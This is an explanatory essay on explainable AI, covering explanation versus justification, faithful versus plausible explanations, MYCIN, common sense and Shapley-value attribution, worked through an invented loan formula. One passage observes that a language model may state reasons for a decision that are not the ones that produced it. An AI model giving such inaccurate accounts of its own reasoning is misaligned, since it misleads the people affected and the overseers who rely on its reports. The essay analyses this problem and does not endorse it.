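# Explanations of AI decisions and how users and organisations act on them

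## What it means to explain an AI decision

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why an AI system produced a particular output, given to a particular person for a particular purpose. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the need for such explanations back to MYCIN, a 1970s medical program with a component for explaining its conclusions. The field, now called explainable AI or XAI, has grown because lenders, employers and hospitals use models that nobody can understand by reading them.

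Consider an invented lender that scores loan applicants with this formula:

Score = 500 + 2 × income − 3 × debt ratio − 40 × missed payments

The table shows one applicant whom the lender refuses and one whom it approves. Income is in thousands a year, the debt ratio is the percentage of income spent on repaying debt, and the lender approves anyone who scores 480 or above.

| | Refused applicant | Comparison applicant | Gap in points |
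|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Income (40; 50) | +80 | +100 | 20 |
| Debt ratio (30; 20) | −90 | −60 | 30 |
| Missed payments (2; 0) | −80 | 0 | 80 |
| Score | 410 | 540 | 130 |

The decision depends on both the score and the cutoff. The lender chose a cutoff of 480, and a score of 410 would have been approved if the cutoff were 400. Martens and colleagues note that AI systems usually combine a model with business rules like this, so a correct explanation of the model can still leave out part of the decision.

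### Formulas people can read and models they cannot

Anyone who has the formula can recalculate the applicant's score on paper. An experienced loan officer could have chosen its four numbers (500, 2, 3 and 40), but in machine learning a training procedure finds them. The procedure runs the model on records of past loans, compares each output with what the borrower later did, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. A neural network learns in much the same way but has far more numbers. It has many layers, and each one multiplies and adds its inputs, applies a nonlinear function and passes the result to the next. A large network has billions of these numbers, and engineers can read every one of them without learning why the model rejected an applicant.

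*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives a strict test for a readable model, called simulatability. A person with the inputs and the model's numbers should be able to work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. The loan formula passes easily, but Lipton points out that a linear formula with a great many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to take in than a compact neural network. Interactions between inputs are another obstacle. A missed payment lowers the score by 40 points for every applicant under the loan formula, but in a neural network its effect can depend on every other input, so there may be no single number to report.

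Lenders care about interpretability. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, cited it as a reason for building its credit models with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum much like the one above into a probability. A lender that prefers a larger model has to rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after the model has given its output.

### Explanation and justification

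"Two missed payments lowered the score by 80 points" explains a lending decision by describing what changed the score, while "Missed payments predict default, and the law lets lenders count them" justifies the decision by saying why it is right or permitted under some norm. Miller (2017) makes the same distinction in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, where a justification gives reasons for thinking a decision good and need not describe how anyone reached it.

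An explanation can be true even if the justification fails. If missed payments turned out not to predict default at all, deducting 80 points for them would be unjustified, but they would still explain the deduction. A decision-maker can also offer a respectable justification for a choice that had some other cause. Lipton gives the example of hiring and college admissions, where journalists and social scientists have shown that talk of "leadership" or "originality" often concealed racial or gender discrimination.

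Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, uses credit scoring to argue that a refused applicant should get a legal justification as well as a technical explanation. People expect a judge to give facts, legal provisions and an argument connecting them, not to describe the neurons that fired during a deliberation. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't just say that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks the same should apply to a bank that relies on a credit score. He is right that a list of weights gives an applicant very little to argue with. But the technical explanation is still needed, because the admissions cases show what goes wrong when a justification is given alone.

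Both questions are easy to confuse with a question about the world. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and note that even data scientists with experience in causal inference mix them up. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. So "asthma lowered the predicted risk" correctly explained the output, but a hospital that took it to mean asthma protects patients would have withheld the treatment that produced the pattern. Similarly, the loan formula doesn't show whether missed payments lead to default or whether a lost job leads to both.

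### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Much of the distinction's present form comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which criticised many researchers for conflating the two. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that the refusal was due to unstable employment, a case similar to one used by Martens and colleagues. Most people would find that reason sensible, so the explanation is plausible, but it is not faithful because the formula does not include employment.

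The loan formula is simple enough to work through by hand and show that the letter's explanation is wrong. A large model is too complex for that, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Checking whether an explanation improves people's decisions does not measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the highlighted punctuation would make them suspicious of the wrong outputs, even though the highlighting would be unrelated to how the model worked.

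Researchers have differed over whether explanations should aim to be plausible. Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the purpose is to build trust or encourage positive action. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues instead that the person asking wants to understand the decision process rather than be persuaded that the decision was correct, so designing for persuasion is an ethical issue. The second view looks clearly better for the loan applicant, who might believe the letter about unstable employment, spend a year finding a steadier job and still have the same 410.

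Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation shorter than the model must lose information, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that there will always be some input on which the two diverge. They therefore ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because nobody can directly observe how a language model makes a decision and the available tests rest on different assumptions.

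A faithful explanation can be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the model's overall behaviour. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) follows this usage. For example, "Your two missed payments lowered your score by 80 points" is a local explanation, while "Every missed payment lowers the score by 40 points" is a global one. Here simple multiplication connects the two, but Górski warns that local and global explanations can differ in a confusing way: income may carry half the weight across all of a model's cases while credit history decides a particular one.

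### What people want when they ask why

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He thought researchers in explainable AI mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and he wanted them to look at the evidence. His first finding is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened *rather than another*. He calls the alternative the foil, and it is usually what they had expected.

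The choice of foil changes the answer. The debt ratio took the most points off the refused applicant's score, 90 against 80 for the missed payments. But the missed payments are the main reason the lender refused this applicant and approved the comparison applicant, because they account for 80 of the 130 points between the two applicants' scores, against 30 for the debt ratio. Both answers are faithful. The applicant might also ask why the lender refused now rather than a year ago. If income and debt have not changed since then and both missed payments are recent, the score a year ago was 490, and the missed payments explain the whole difference. If the foil is a smaller loan, the answer can come only from the lender's policy, because the formula does not include the size of the loan.

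Contrast makes explaining easier because the explainer only has to cite a cause that has no counterpart in the foil, and can ignore everything the two cases share, such as the 500 points that every applicant starts with. But people tend to leave the foil unsaid. "Why did you refuse me?" could mean any of the questions above, and Miller suggests that an explainer who can't find out which one is meant should compare the case with a normal one. Miller also reports Van Bouwel and Weber's objection that there isn't always a foil, because people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity and want the full causal story.

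His second finding is that people want only one or two causes, and choose them in predictable ways. In a study by Kahneman and Tversky, participants read about a Mr Jones who died when a truck hit his car, and completed a sentence beginning "if only". Those who read that he had taken an unusual route home tended to imagine him taking his usual one, and those who read that he had left early tended to imagine him leaving on time. Participants who took the side of the truck driver's family more often changed something the driver had done. People pick out what was abnormal, and the events they consider depend on whose side they are on. They are likely to pick out a missed payment because it is more unusual than an income of 40.

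Short explanations have drawbacks, though. Miller describes an experiment in which Kulesza and colleagues varied how correct a song recommender's explanations were and how many of the underlying causes they covered. Participants given correct but incomplete explanations liked them least and asked for clarification more often. Those given explanations that were both correct and complete understood the system best, but this took effort.

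People also tend to choose simple explanations over more likely ones. Lombrozo described a patient with several symptoms, and participants preferred a single disease as the explanation even when the figures they were given made a combination of diseases more likely, although seeing the figures weakened this preference. Miller adds that statistics make poor explanations unless they come with a cause. If the applicant is told that people with two missed payments default more often, the applicant will probably ask why that is.

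Lastly, explaining is a kind of conversation. Miller adopts the psychologist Hilton's idea that explanations follow the ordinary rules of cooperative conversation: the speaker should say what they believe to be true, say as much as the listener needs, stay relevant and be clear. An explainer should therefore leave out what the listener already knows. Our applicant presumably remembers missing two payments, so the useful information is that this lowered the score by 80 points. For Miller, a system that only displays the causes of its output has done the attribution, which is often the easy part, but has not yet explained the output to anyone.

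Much of this evidence comes from people reading short stories about accidents, illnesses and other people's behaviour. We are inferring that they will want the same from a credit model. Miller supports this inference with de Graaf and Malle's argument that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and so expect human-style explanations from them. The inference seems a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't establish what the applicant wants the explanation for.

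### One word for several aims

Lipton criticises researchers for calling their models "interpretable" without defining the word. When he collected their reasons for wanting interpretability, he found several different ones. Some wanted grounds for trusting a model. Others wanted to learn about causes in the world, to know whether a model would still work in new conditions, to give human decision-makers more information, or to check that decisions were fair. He argues that people care about all of these aims, but the usual score for predictive accuracy does not capture them.

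Success at one of them is little evidence of success at the rest. A lender can read the whole loan formula and still not know whether it will keep working through a recession. Nor can the lender tell whether the formula is fair without knowing who tends to miss payments and why. Lipton recommends that anyone who claims interpretability fix a definition, and that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation state its objective and show evidence that the explanation meets it. The field has been slow to follow this advice. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles and noted that researchers still often use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably.

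### Four people and one refusal

Explanations have different aims largely because they serve different people. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) divides these people into developers, validators, operators and subjects, and other authors use similar categories. The four that matter in the loan example are the developer who built the model, the user who works with its output (the loan officer), the affected person (the applicant), and the regulator.

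The developer wants to know whether the model works as intended, including whether the training data supported 40 points for a missed payment and whether the software counts a payment that arrived a day late as missed. The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the score. If the applicant has a letter showing that one of the missed payments was a bank's mistake, the officer can work out that the correct score is 450, which is still a refusal, and look at the rest of the file. The applicant wants to know which facts counted, whether the lender has them right and what would change the decision. A regulator is less interested in this applicant than in the thousands of people the same formula has scored, and needs documentation and a justification as well as an explanation.

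An explanation that suits one audience can fail another. Górski argues that when lenders give consumers explanations designed for developers, such as average weights, the right to an explanation can become useless in practice. Martens and colleagues point out that interests can also conflict, since telling applicants exactly what income would have got them the loan reveals the bank's threshold. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) observes that even the lawyer of someone harmed by a system may be unable to audit it, or to make sense of the raw data if an audit takes place. *GFGE* (2026) notes that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc output automatically meets the recipient's need.

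However, the same person may take the viewpoints of several of the four roles at different times, including roles that are not their own, according to interviews by Hoffman and colleagues reported in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025). The interviewees wanted both local and global explanations, preferably with the global ones tied to particular cases. A loan officer who has to tell the applicant about the refusal and defend the lender's formula to an auditor would also want both.

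## Reasons, background knowledge and common sense

The loan formula deducts 40 points for each missed payment but doesn't include the reason. A loan officer who has to defend the deduction needs to know something the formula leaves out, for example that people who miss payments on one debt often miss them on the next. Researchers encountered this gap in the 1970s when they tried to build explanations into expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists.

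### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN advised doctors on which organism was causing an infection and which drugs to give. Its rules had the form "if these findings hold, there is this much evidence for that conclusion", and it worked backwards from the conclusions. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could settle the identity, then sought the facts those rules needed by trying further rules or asking the doctor.

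MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that Edward Shortliffe, the program's main developer, had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. His research group realised that the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes the explanation system the group built for MYCIN. In one example, MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to use. It has already established three facts about the organism: its reaction to a laboratory stain, its rod shape and its ability to live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, these facts are strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's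 scale) that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY brings up the higher goal of identifying the organism. The doctor can also type HOW to ask how MYCIN established a fact. It replies "You said so" when asked about the stain, and cites another rule when asked about oxygen.

MYCIN could do this because it kept a record of each goal, the rules it had tried and the reason any rule had failed. The WHY command moved up this record and the HOW command moved down it. These explanations were faithful to its reasoning because MYCIN reached its conclusions by applying the same rules it printed.

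But a faithful replay may not contain anything a doctor would accept as a reason. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, points out that MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, which was the order people had entered them in. If a doctor asked why it considered alcoholism before steroids, the true answer could be that rule 535 comes before rule 543.

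### What one rule leaves out

Clancey discovered how little the replays explained when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule told MYCIN not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that he knew what all the words in it meant and still couldn't see why it was correct. The reasoning behind it runs as follows:

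1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug settles in the child's growing bones.
3. The child's permanent teeth discolour.
4. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
5. The doctor should therefore not give the drug.

MYCIN's rule goes directly from the first step to the last. It gives the right advice without the middle steps because they are the same for every child, but a doctor needs them to judge an unusual case. If a child had a dangerous infection and no other drug would work, a doctor would need to know that the drug stains teeth to weigh that harm against the infection, and might then decide to give the drug anyway.

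An explanation could always include more intermediate steps. Someone could ask how the drug settles in bone, and Clancey notes that the answer soon involves the theory of chemical bonds. He thinks most people will be satisfied once they hear about the teeth, because that connects the rule to something they already understand. They don't need to be told why people don't want black teeth. So even a medical explanation ends in ordinary knowledge, and how long it has to be depends on what the listener knows.

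Other MYCIN rules relied on ordinary knowledge. One stated that a male patient is not pregnant. Another checked that the patient was over 17 before considering alcoholism, on the assumption that children are not alcoholics. MYCIN had no record of that assumption, so it could not have explained the check.

Clancey found that the doctors who supplied the rules very often couldn't explain why a rule they believed and followed was correct, or gave a rationale so slowly and tentatively that they clearly hadn't been using it. By 1993 he had come to see a rule's justification as a record of why its designers chose it, including what had gone wrong with the previous version, and no longer as objective proof that the rule is correct. He thought people could find any number of arguments for or against a rule as circumstances changed.

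### Writing the missing knowledge down

*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes a program that calculated doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess, and explained its calculations by translating its own code into English. It could report that it set a reduction factor to 0.75 if the patient's blood calcium was above 10, but it couldn't give the medical reason. Digitalis and high calcium both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, and together they can cause a dangerous rhythm. The programmer needed to know this to write the code, but the program could run without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

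Swartout watched medical students and doctors use the program in 1979 and answered their questions himself. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program's explanation routines could not have given this reason.

Swartout built a system called XPLAIN, which starts with a set of medical facts, such as the effect of calcium on the heart, and general principles about how to treat patients. An automatic programmer uses both to write the dosing program and records how each piece of code came from them. When a doctor asks for a reason, XPLAIN looks it up in that record. The simplest repair would be to store a written reason beside each piece of code, but Swartout rejects this because a programmer can change the code and forget to change the text, after which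 the program gives a reason that no longer matches what it does.

This is better than stored text because the same facts produce both the program and its explanations. But it takes far more work, since someone has to write down all the relevant medical knowledge before the program exists. That is feasible for digitalis dosing because the subject is narrow, but it isn't feasible for everyday life.

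### Common sense and the stuck traffic light

In *Machines like Us* (2022), the computer scientists Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque define common sense as the ability to use ordinary knowledge gained from experience to achieve ordinary practical goals. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021), they complain that AI researchers have mostly collected facts instead of working on this ability. The largest collection, Cyc, dates from the 1980s and holds millions of items such as "if someone dies, they stay dead". It can draw conclusions from them, but the user decides which question to ask and what to do with the answer. Brachman and Levesque call such systems "fact calculators".

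In their account, people use common sense when a routine breaks down. They drive to work without much thought until something odd happens, then make a quick guess based on what they have seen before. If that fails, they stop and think harder. TechTalks' *How to solve AI's "common sense" problem* (2022) quotes the book's claim that anything requiring a sizable mental effort is not common sense.

The main example in *Machines like Us* is a self-driving car on its way to collect groceries. In Penguin Random House's summary of the book, the car meets a traffic light stuck on red and waits indefinitely, although it has been programmed to drive better than its owner. A review by the AI researcher Henry Kautz describes more of the example. After five minutes at the light, a driver would look for an explanation. The light may be broken, in which case the driver can turn round and cross at the next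 junction. But if it is the Fourth of July and a marching band is approaching, the city has probably closed the street for a parade, and the driver needs a route that avoids it or a different shop.

The argument from this example is that a car relying only on rules or past examples will sometimes meet a situation they don't cover, because no designer can list everything that will happen on a road. To act sensibly then, the car has to work out what is going on, which takes knowledge of things like traffic lights and parades. It also has to take account of the purpose of the trip, which is to get groceries, since another shop may do just as well. A car that chose its route this way would have a reason for turning round, namely that the light was broken and it still needed to reach the shop.

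Brachman and Levesque conclude that a trustworthy autonomous system must have reasons for what it does and be able to take advice. They think both depend on common sense, and that nobody should deploy an autonomous system that lacks it.

The argument is more convincing for cars than for the invented lender. A credit formula handles one kind of case. If someone notices that a case is unusual, the lender can send it to a loan officer, who supplies the common sense.

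### Taking advice

The second requirement goes back to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. In a 1959 paper, he proposed the advice taker, a program that people could improve by telling it things instead of rewriting it. He said that a program has common sense if it can work out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows. Under this definition, a program needs common sense to use advice. For example, "the bridge is closed" is useful only to a program that can infer that it needs another route.

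In *Discussion of the Paper*, Bar-Hillel told McCarthy that his proposal belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas" and that its philosophical assumptions were highly unclear.

The loan formula is an example of a system that cannot take advice. Suppose a computer failure at the applicant's bank caused both missed payments, and a manager tells the loan officer not to count payments missed for that reason. The officer understands and can recalculate the score as 490, which is an approval. The formula has no input for the cause of a missed payment, so someone has to change the count by hand or rewrite the formula.

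Brachman doubts that neural networks do much better. In TechTarget's *How common is commonsense AI?*, he says that people typically can't give them small pieces of advice, such as that a town doesn't allow right turns. According to the Institute for Experiential AI's *Giving AI Some Common Sense* (2024), his reason is that a system must isolate the particular belief that advice concerns before it can take the advice, and he finds it hard to see how current networks would do that. The first remark now looks too strong, because anyone can type such advice to a language model, and the model will often follow it. The point about beliefs still has some force, because advice typed into a conversation doesn't change the model's stored numbers, so the next user's conversation starts without it.

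### Probabilities and knowledge from text

Kautz (2023), in his review *Machines Like Us*, admires Brachman and Levesque's book for its account of what a machine would have to know, but thinks the reasoning methods they propose are inadequate. They want to store knowledge as symbols that a program can manipulate, with default assumptions such as "a red light soon turns green". Kautz objects that any surprise has an unlimited number of possible explanations, so a system needs a general way to find the most likely one. He argues that without probabilities, programmers would have to write a rule to break the tie between every pair of explanations in every situation.

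Probabilities avoid this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a broken light is ten times as common as a parade, and that a driver is a thousand times more likely to hear a marching band if there is a parade than if there isn't. Before hearing the band, the driver should favour the broken light by ten to one. Afterwards, the parade is a hundred times more likely than the broken light (1,000 ÷ 10). Nobody had to write a rule about bands and traffic lights to get this result. Kautz recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams of how facts affect each other's probabilities, which let a program do this kind of calculation for many facts at once.

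A different reply is that a machine can pick up common sense from text, so nobody has to write it down. In *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, Choi (2022) stresses the importance of language for modelling intuitive reasoning and argues that formal logic has fundamental limits. Brachman and Levesque asked in their book what the alternative to symbols was, and answered "so far, none". Language models have since weakened that claim. By 2024 Brachman accepted that some large neural systems gave convincingly commonsensical answers, and he thought it conceivable that a purely neural system could one day behave sensibly overall. He still objected that sensible behaviour means combining many small facts to pursue a goal, which answering separate questions does not test.

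### How researchers test common sense

In 2012 Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern introduced Winograd schemas, one of the best-known tests of commonsense knowledge. Each schema uses an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs this knowledge to resolve. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if we change "big" to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so the reader has to know how containers work.

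The test stopped being informative within a decade. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2019 several language models trained on similar problems were more than 90% accurate. Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019) suspected that models were exploiting accidental clues in the wording, so for *WinoGrande* they collected about 44,000 new problems and filtered out those with such clues. The best models of the time scored between 59% and 79% on the new test, compared with 94% for people. A high score on the original schemas was therefore poor evidence of common sense.

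CoS-E, which Rajani and colleagues released in 2019, adds human explanations to a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. People highlighted the words in each question that supported the correct answer and wrote a short reason for it. ECQA, by Aggarwal and colleagues (2021), covers about 11,000 of these questions in more detail, with facts that support the right option, facts that count against the wrong ones, and a full explanation in prose. Researchers can use both data sets to test whether a model gives a good reason for an answer, but not whether that reason affected the model's choice, because the human explanations describe why the answer is right.

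All these tests assume that people agree on the right answer. Whiting and Watts (2024) measured this agreement in *A Framework for Quantifying Individual and Collective Common Sense*. They had 2,046 people rate 4,407 claims, and counted a claim as common sense to the extent that people agreed about it and expected others to agree too. Plainly worded factual claims about the physical world scored highest. But even fairly small groups had only a small fraction of the claims in common. This makes explanations harder to write, because an explanation has to stop at something the reader already accepts.

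Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) then applied the same approach to language models. Most of the models they tested scored below the median person, and the largest commercial models had no clear advantage over smaller open ones. The models look weaker here than on multiple-choice tests, but this approach measures agreement with people, and a model can disagree with most people and still be right. Companies have also replaced the tested models since then.

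### Answering sensibly and saying why

A system that answers everyday questions sensibly may still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. Likewise, the doctors who worked on MYCIN followed good rules that they often couldn't justify. According to Brachman, people in general are mostly unaware of the computations behind their decisions and may not notice how a piece of advice has changed them.

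MYCIN could report exactly which rule it had used but couldn't explain why the rule made sense. A language model can usually give that explanation, but the reasons it states for a decision may not be the ones that produced it. Suppose a lender replaced the formula with a language model, which refused our applicant and gave the missed payments as the reason. That reason would be plausible even if the debt ratio had decided the case.

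In TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems*, Levesque argues that the right principles have to guide what a system does, and that knowing them and reciting them on request isn't enough. XPLAIN met that standard for digitalis. If someone had removed the fact about calcium before XPLAIN wrote the dosing program, XPLAIN would have had no basis for including the calcium check, and the program would have neither reduced the dose nor given the explanation.

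## Readable models and feature attribution

When the invented lender uses its loan formula, the calculation itself explains a refusal. The refused applicant scored 130 points lower than the comparison applicant, with 20 of those points due to income, 30 to the debt ratio and 80 to the missed payments.

This list is a feature attribution, an explanation that shows how much each input contributed to the output. For a large model, a post-hoc procedure has to calculate these contributions, and different procedures give different answers. An organisation can avoid that problem by using only interpretable models, such as the loan formula.

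### The case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should stop explaining black box models, meaning models that are too complicated for anyone to understand or that their owners keep secret. She objects mainly to post-hoc explanations. If an explanation matched the black box on every case, people could use the explanation instead of the black box. An explanation that matches it on only 90% of cases is wrong for one person in ten.

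An explanation can also match a model's outputs but be wrong about the reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and said that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so race could have mattered in the journalists' model even if COMPAS did not use it.

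Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is. They would see this at once in a model they could read. She also worries about typing errors, because COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a formula with three inputs.

A computer can build an interpretable model from data. An algorithm called CORELS, which Rudin helped to develop, searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises this sum:

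Share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If it is 0.01, the algorithm keeps an extra rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the cases. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to eliminate most of them. On data from Broward County in Florida, it found the best list in under a minute. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that the list's error rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

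A related algorithm, RiskSLIM, produces scorecards like the lender's, with small whole numbers as weights. Its scorecard for re-arrest within three years has five lines, and the total runs from −1 (a risk of 11.9%) to 4 (95.3%).

### What interpretable models cost in accuracy

Rudin argues that readable models can be as accurate as black boxes, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as income or the number of missed payments. She calls the common belief that they must be less accurate a myth. In 2018 FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and won one of the prizes. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data.

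Rudin suggests why simple models might often fit data about as well as complex ones. Many different models usually fit a limited dataset about equally well, and if this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. Readability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but reading the results helped her team find and correct errors in the data, which made a bigger difference.

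Other evidence partly supports her. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Researchers have since improved a more flexible kind of interpretable model, the generalised additive model (GAM), which replaces each fixed weight with a curve and adds up the results (*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, 2025). A lender's GAM could deduct 60 points for the first missed payment and only 20 for the second, and a loan officer could still read each curve separately. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues evaluated these newer GAMs in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (2025). *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes their results as strong evidence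 against a trade-off between performance and interpretability.

Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Methods that search for a formula and GAMs built from many small trees did best at predicting numbers. But on yes-or-no tasks such as predicting default, no method was consistently best, so a lender would have to try several.

The performance lost by using an interpretable model varies a great deal between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on a score from 0 to 1. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, a popular black box that adds up many decision trees, scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.476 and XGBoost 0.942. A single decision tree scored 0.844 on that second dataset, so choosing the wrong kind of interpretable model caused much of the gap.

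In two other papers, readable models did modestly worse than black boxes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports that a black box ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for a GAM. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes a system for allocating donated kidneys that settled 93.5% of cases with interpretable rules. Its average decision cost was 9.1% higher than XGBoost's, but on the clearest cases the rules did essentially as well.

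However, XGBoost is no longer the best black-box model to compare with. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on a new neural network for tabular data, reproduces a public leaderboard from October 2026 on which XGBoost ranks 36th of 99 methods. Neural networks trained on many other tables before being applied to the user's data now take most of the top places. Comparisons with XGBoost may therefore understate what a lender gives up by choosing a scorecard.

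Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task. This seems a sensible rule, because a lender can't tell from averages over other people's datasets how much accuracy it would lose on its own loans by using an interpretable model. Górski notes that financial institutions often prefer simple algorithms anyway, because their staff find them easier to work with.

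### Text and images

The argument for interpretable models is weaker for text and images. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) notes that traditional interpretable models typically lose accuracy when the data have very many inputs or the inputs combine in complicated ways. Text and images have both features. A missed payment means much the same thing in every application, but a pixel in the same position may show a bird's beak in one photograph and the sky in another. The meaning of a word also depends on the words around it, so a formula that deducted points for "late" would penalise an applicant whose landlord wrote "never late with the rent".

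Rudin accepts that nobody has a clear definition of interpretability for images. She proposes a neural network with an extra layer of prototypes, which are typical parts of training images. To identify a bird, the network compares parts of the photograph with stored examples, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities. These comparisons are part of the network's calculation rather than a post-hoc explanation, and Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. But a neural network still computes the similarities, so the reader can see that it matched two throats but not which features made them match.

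For text, no readable model comes close to matching a large language model. A lender could still use a language model to read bank statements and enter the number of missed payments into the loan formula. The loan officer could then follow the scoring, but not how the language model had counted the payments.

### Dividing the gap when inputs interact

Suppose the lender adds a rule that deducts 30 points if the debt ratio is above 25 and the applicant has missed any payment. The refused applicant now scores 380 and the comparison applicant still scores 540, so the gap is 160 points. The old shares add up to only 130, and it isn't obvious how to divide the other 30 between the debt ratio and the missed payments, because the rule applies only when both conditions are met.

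The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a general version of this problem in 1953, when he asked how a team should divide what its members earn together. For the loan, the inputs are the members and the gap is what they have to divide. He listed four conditions (axioms) that a fair division should meet:

- The shares add up to the whole gap.
- Two inputs get equal shares if they always make the same difference, whatever the other inputs are.
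- An input that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- If the score is the sum of two parts, an input's share of the whole is the sum of its shares of the parts.

Shapley proved that only one division meets all four conditions. It can be calculated by starting with the comparison applicant, switching the inputs one at a time to the refused applicant's values, and recording how much the score changes at each step. Each input's share is the average change it produces across every possible order of switching.

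| Order of switching | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt ratio, missed payments | −20 | −30 | −110 |
| Income, missed payments, debt ratio | −20 | −60 | −80 |
| Debt ratio, income, missed payments | −20 | −30 | −110 |
| Debt ratio, missed payments, income | −20 | −30 | −110 |
| Missed payments, income, debt ratio | −20 | −60 | −80 |
| Missed payments, debt ratio, income | −20 | −60 | −80 |
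| Average (Shapley value) | −20 | −45 | −95 |

The averages add up to −160. The debt ratio and the missed payments trigger the rule together, and whichever comes second in an order is assigned all 30 points. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each is assigned an average of 15 points from the rule.

The usual formula groups together orders that give the same result:

Share of input j = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

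Here S is a set of inputs already switched, |S| is the number of inputs in S, v(S) is the score after switching them, and n is the total number of inputs. The sum covers every set S that leaves out j.

The axioms give the same answer without the table. The fourth axiom lets us treat the old formula and the new rule separately. Income does not affect the rule, so it gets none of the 30 points. The debt ratio and the missed payments have the same role in the rule, so they get 15 each. The equal split therefore comes from Shapley's idea of fairness, and someone who thinks the applicant's real fault was missing payments could reasonably disagree with it.

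The shares also don't show the rule used to calculate the score. An applicant told "−45 for your debt ratio" can't tell that 15 of those points depended on a missed payment. A lender with a readable formula can tell the applicant the rule itself.

### SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients

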